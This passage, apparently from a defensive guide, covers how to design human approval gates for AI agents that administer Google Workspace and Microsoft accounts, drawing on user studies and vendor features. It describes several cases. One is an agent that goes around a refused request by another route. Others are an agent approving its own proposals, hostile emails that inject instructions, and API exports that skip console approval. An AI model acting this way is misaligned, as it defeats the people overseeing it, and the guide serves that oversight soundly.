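Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Yan's participants, who were a different group, did not behave that way. When they had to approve each action, 12 of 34 agreed to the permanent deletion, the same number as agreed to the insurance.

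Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts. This could mean that people click without reading, or that 93% of the requests were fine. An organisation can find out which is true of its own approvers only by testing them with requests it knows to be wrong. For example, it could occasionally propose removing a dummy account from a group where it plainly belongs, and count how often approvers refuse. If they often miss these errors, the organisation should send them fewer prompts or put better information in each one.

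### What a prompt should show

Suppose a manager asks an agent to free up Dana Price's licence, and on 1 March the agent proposes to delete her Google account. An approval prompt showing only her email address and "delete user" would be accurate but would leave out most of what the administrator needs to know. The failures above suggest four things to include.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Evidence |
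|---|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes Dana Price's account, with her mail, calendars and 212 files that only she owns | Yan used plain descriptions in every design, so their benefit was not measured |
| People affected | Dana, and 14 colleagues who use those files | Li and colleagues tested prompts that name files and recipients, but did not measure how many mistakes people caught |
| Way back and deadline | A super administrator can restore the account until 21 March if a suitable licence is free | Salerno and colleagues recommend showing reversibility; untested |
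| Anything not asked for | The request was for a licence; archiving the account would also free one | Untested |

Conleash makes approval prompts more specific by letting users limit which files an agent may send and to whom, and it asks again when a call goes beyond those limits. In one of the recorded tasks, an agent emails a quarterly update to colleagues, as requested, and then sends confidential revenue figures to two outside addresses. An ordinary prompt offers to allow the email tool once or always, and choosing "always" would also allow the email to the outside addresses.

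Each of the 16 participants did three comparison tasks with ordinary prompts and three with Conleash. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and were more confident with Conleash that they understood what they had allowed. Because the Conleash permissions were narrow, granting more of them did not give the agent unlimited access. However, Li and colleagues did not report whether participants refused more of the harmful actions with Conleash, which is what an organisation most needs to know.

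Conleash's rules also cannot express "never add external attendees to calendar events", because they cannot tell internal addresses from external ones. An organisation's own gate can check addresses against its directory.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a deadline for undoing a change leads to better decisions. A deadline could help administrators save their attention for irreversible deletions, but it could also make them careless, since a mistake feels less serious when there are 20 days to fix it. The prompt for the old timesheet included the word "permanently", and a third of the people asked to approve each action still approved it.

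The software can work out the effect, the people and the deadline by looking things up. Spotting an action nobody asked for is harder because it requires comparing the call with the request. In Yan's experiment, the model that reviewed actions was given the user's task, and it flagged all seven overreaching actions along with three necessary ones. But participants were told only that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and they approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time. A prompt that read "you did not ask for this" might have led them to approve fewer, and it would have been correct for seven of the ten flagged actions.

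A reviewer that looks only for dangerous actions would miss many that go beyond what the user has allowed. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 such calls. Claude Code's automatic mode, which judges whether an action is risky in itself, stopped six. Li and colleagues' own software, Conleash, which compares each call with earlier permissions, flagged 278. They also defined what counted as going beyond permission, which favours Conleash. The comparison is still useful, because an edit can look harmless but be in the wrong project.

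The approval prompt should also let the administrator refuse either the single call or the whole aim. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. Similarly, if an administrator refuses a request to delete Dana's account, the agent might try to remove her licence instead, which in Microsoft 365 starts a 30-day countdown to losing her mail.

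### Who should approve

The person who made the request knows what they meant. In the contractor example, the manager noticed that two people had taken permanent jobs. An administrator is more likely to know that deleting an account affects its calendars. A good approval step may need both the requester and an administrator, especially before a deletion.

None of these studies tested a second approver. If two people each independently blocked 59.6% of mistakes, about 16% (0.404 × 0.404) would get past both. In practice, they would often miss the same mistakes because they see the same prompt, and each may assume the other has checked. Asking them different questions should help, for example by having the manager confirm the names and the administrator confirm the effects.

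### Google's two-person approval

Google's version is called multi-party approval. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* explains it with an administrator who wants to stop requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in:

1. A super administrator opens the setting in the Admin console and tries to switch it from on to off.
2. The console responds that another administrator must approve the change. The requester can add a message before sending the request.
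3. The approver gets an email with a link to a page that names the requester and shows the current and proposed settings.
4. If the approver agrees, Google makes the change without any further action from the requester. If nobody answers within three days, the request expires.

The before-and-after view shows how a setting would change but not how many people the change would affect. If an agent drafted the optional message, the approver should rely on the before and after values and treat the message as the agent's own account of its work.

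The feature covers these settings:

| Area | Changes that can require a second administrator |
|---|---|
| Sign-in and security | Two-step verification, account recovery, session control, login challenges, passwordless sign-in, the Advanced Protection Program, single sign-on through another company, context-aware access, domain-wide delegation |
| Calendar | Sharing, general settings, third-party archiving |
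| Groups | Sharing settings |
| Domains | Changes through the Domains API |
| Vault | Creating an export |

Deleting a user and changing a group's members are not on the list, so the second approval for the contractors' accounts on day 35 has to come from the company's own gate. Role assignments are also not on the list, but according to Google's instructions for assigning roles, they wait for approval. An administrator should test whether they do before relying on it.

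Domain-wide delegation is probably the most valuable entry for an organisation that uses agents, because a second super administrator can stop a careless grant before an agent can use it.

Google's multi-party approval is off by default and requires at least two super administrators, according to *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025). It comes with the Enterprise Standard and Plus, Enterprise Essentials Plus, and Education Standard and Plus editions, but not with the Business editions a small company might use.

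Agents mostly work through APIs, where approval often has its own setting. An organisation that requires approval for changes to single sign-on in the console, for example, has to turn it on separately for changes made through the API. When Google (2025) extended the approval feature to Vault exports last December, it exempted exports made through the API so as not to disrupt automation. An agent with API access can therefore export mail at once, even where a person using the console may have to wait for a colleague's approval. An organisation that wants to prevent this has to use its own approval step or deny the agent permission to export.

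### What Microsoft's approvals cover

Microsoft Entra's Privileged Identity Management can keep an administrator role inactive until its holder asks to use it, and can require someone else to approve that request. The approval lasts for a limited period and covers the whole role, so an agent acting for someone whose User Administrator role has just become active can delete one account or 40 without another approval. This check does not apply to an agent that runs on application permissions, because it does not use a person's role.

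Intune, Microsoft's service for managing devices and applications, has an approval process more like Google's. A second administrator must approve each protected change, such as wiping a device, before it goes ahead. Requiring approval for a wipe is sensible because it cannot be undone. But the process does not cover Entra accounts or group membership, so here too an organisation needs its own approval step for the operations that agents are most likely to perform.

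### Approval in Workspace Studio

In Workspace Studio, approval can come from a different person, the user. The product's automations, called flows, could originally draft an email but not send it. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), published on 17 August, announced steps that send messages and edit shared files, and a setting that makes users confirm any step that shares data externally. Google began rolling out the administrators' controls that day, and the new steps reached users from 20 August or 1 September, depending on the organisation's release schedule.

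The flow's own user gives the approval, without a second administrator. This works as a check on intention because the user knows whether the client was supposed to get the file. It does not protect against a user who wants to leak something, and it does not apply when a flow shares a redundancy list with the entire company.

According to Google's *Require approval for flows*, administrators can set approval to "Always", "Let user decide" or "Never". External sharing defaults to "Let user decide", which currently works exactly like "Always", but Google plans to change it so that users can approve a step permanently. In the Conleash study, 13 of the 16 participants used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, so an organisation that wants every external message confirmed should select "Always" now.

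The approval setting for steps that use other companies' services defaults to "Never", because those services are off by default. An administrator who switches them on should also check this setting, or the steps may run without approval.

| Feature | What waits | Who approves | Account deletion and membership changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google multi-party approval | A change to a listed setting | A second administrator | Not covered |
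| Microsoft role activation | Use of an administrator role | A designated approver | Held only until the role is active |
| Intune multi-administrator approval | A protected change to devices or applications | A second administrator | Not covered |
| Workspace Studio approval | A step that shares data externally | The flow's user | Not covered |

### Keeping the agent out of the approver's role

An approval is useful only if the agent cannot give it. If a hostile instruction in an email leads an agent to propose opening a group to outsiders, and the same agent can answer approval requests, it will probably approve its own proposal. A second agent is little better as an approver if it reads the same email or runs on the same model, because the same text may mislead both. Zhong and colleagues separated proposing from approving in YoloFS, where an agent can stage changes to files but cannot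 commit them.

Since June 2025, Google has required a reviewer to hold the right to make a change as well as the right to review it. This ensures that approvers have authority over what they approve, but giving an agent these rights just to help with the approval queue would also let it submit changes of its own.

If an approver connects an AI agent to their administrator account, or lets it control a browser in which they have signed in, the agent may be able to click "approve" itself. Approvers should use a separate account for approvals, with no agents connected to it. The organisation's own approval gate should refuse any approval made with the agent's credentials and require a fresh sign-in from a named person.

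One person with two super administrator accounts defeats the purpose in the same way. Google checks that two accounts took part, so the organisation has to make sure that they belong to two people.

### When a change cannot wait

A second approver delays every change, including urgent ones. Google lets only super administrators approve changes to two-step verification, account recovery or domain-wide delegation, so if an organization has two super administrators, each has only one colleague who can approve such a change. If that colleague is on holiday, a request made on Friday afternoon expires on Monday afternoon and the change isn't made.

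Two details of Google's system can make the delay worse. While one request to change a setting is pending, a new request has to wait until the first expires or someone approves, denies or cancels it, so a forgotten minor request could hold up an important one for up to three days. Approvers who hold their rights through a group get no email about new requests, so they have to remember to check the page.

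More approvers reduce the wait. If each has a 70% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. This assumes that their availability is independent, but approvers in the same time zone or at the same conference may all be unavailable at once.

For some changes, waiting is riskier than acting. If an attacker is reading Dana's mail at night, every hour adds irreversible disclosures. If her account were suspended by mistake, she would lose some working time and, in Google Workspace, the messages people sent her meanwhile. An organisation can reasonably let one on-call administrator approve a suspension, or let the agent suspend an account by itself, and have a second person review it the next morning.

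Any exception that lets an agent suspend accounts without approval should be narrow, because an attacker could use a hostile email to trick the agent into suspending every administrator, leaving nobody to reverse the damage. The rule could limit the agent to one account at a time and exclude administrators and accounts that run essential services. Deletion, new administrator rights and wider sharing can usually wait for a second person's approval.
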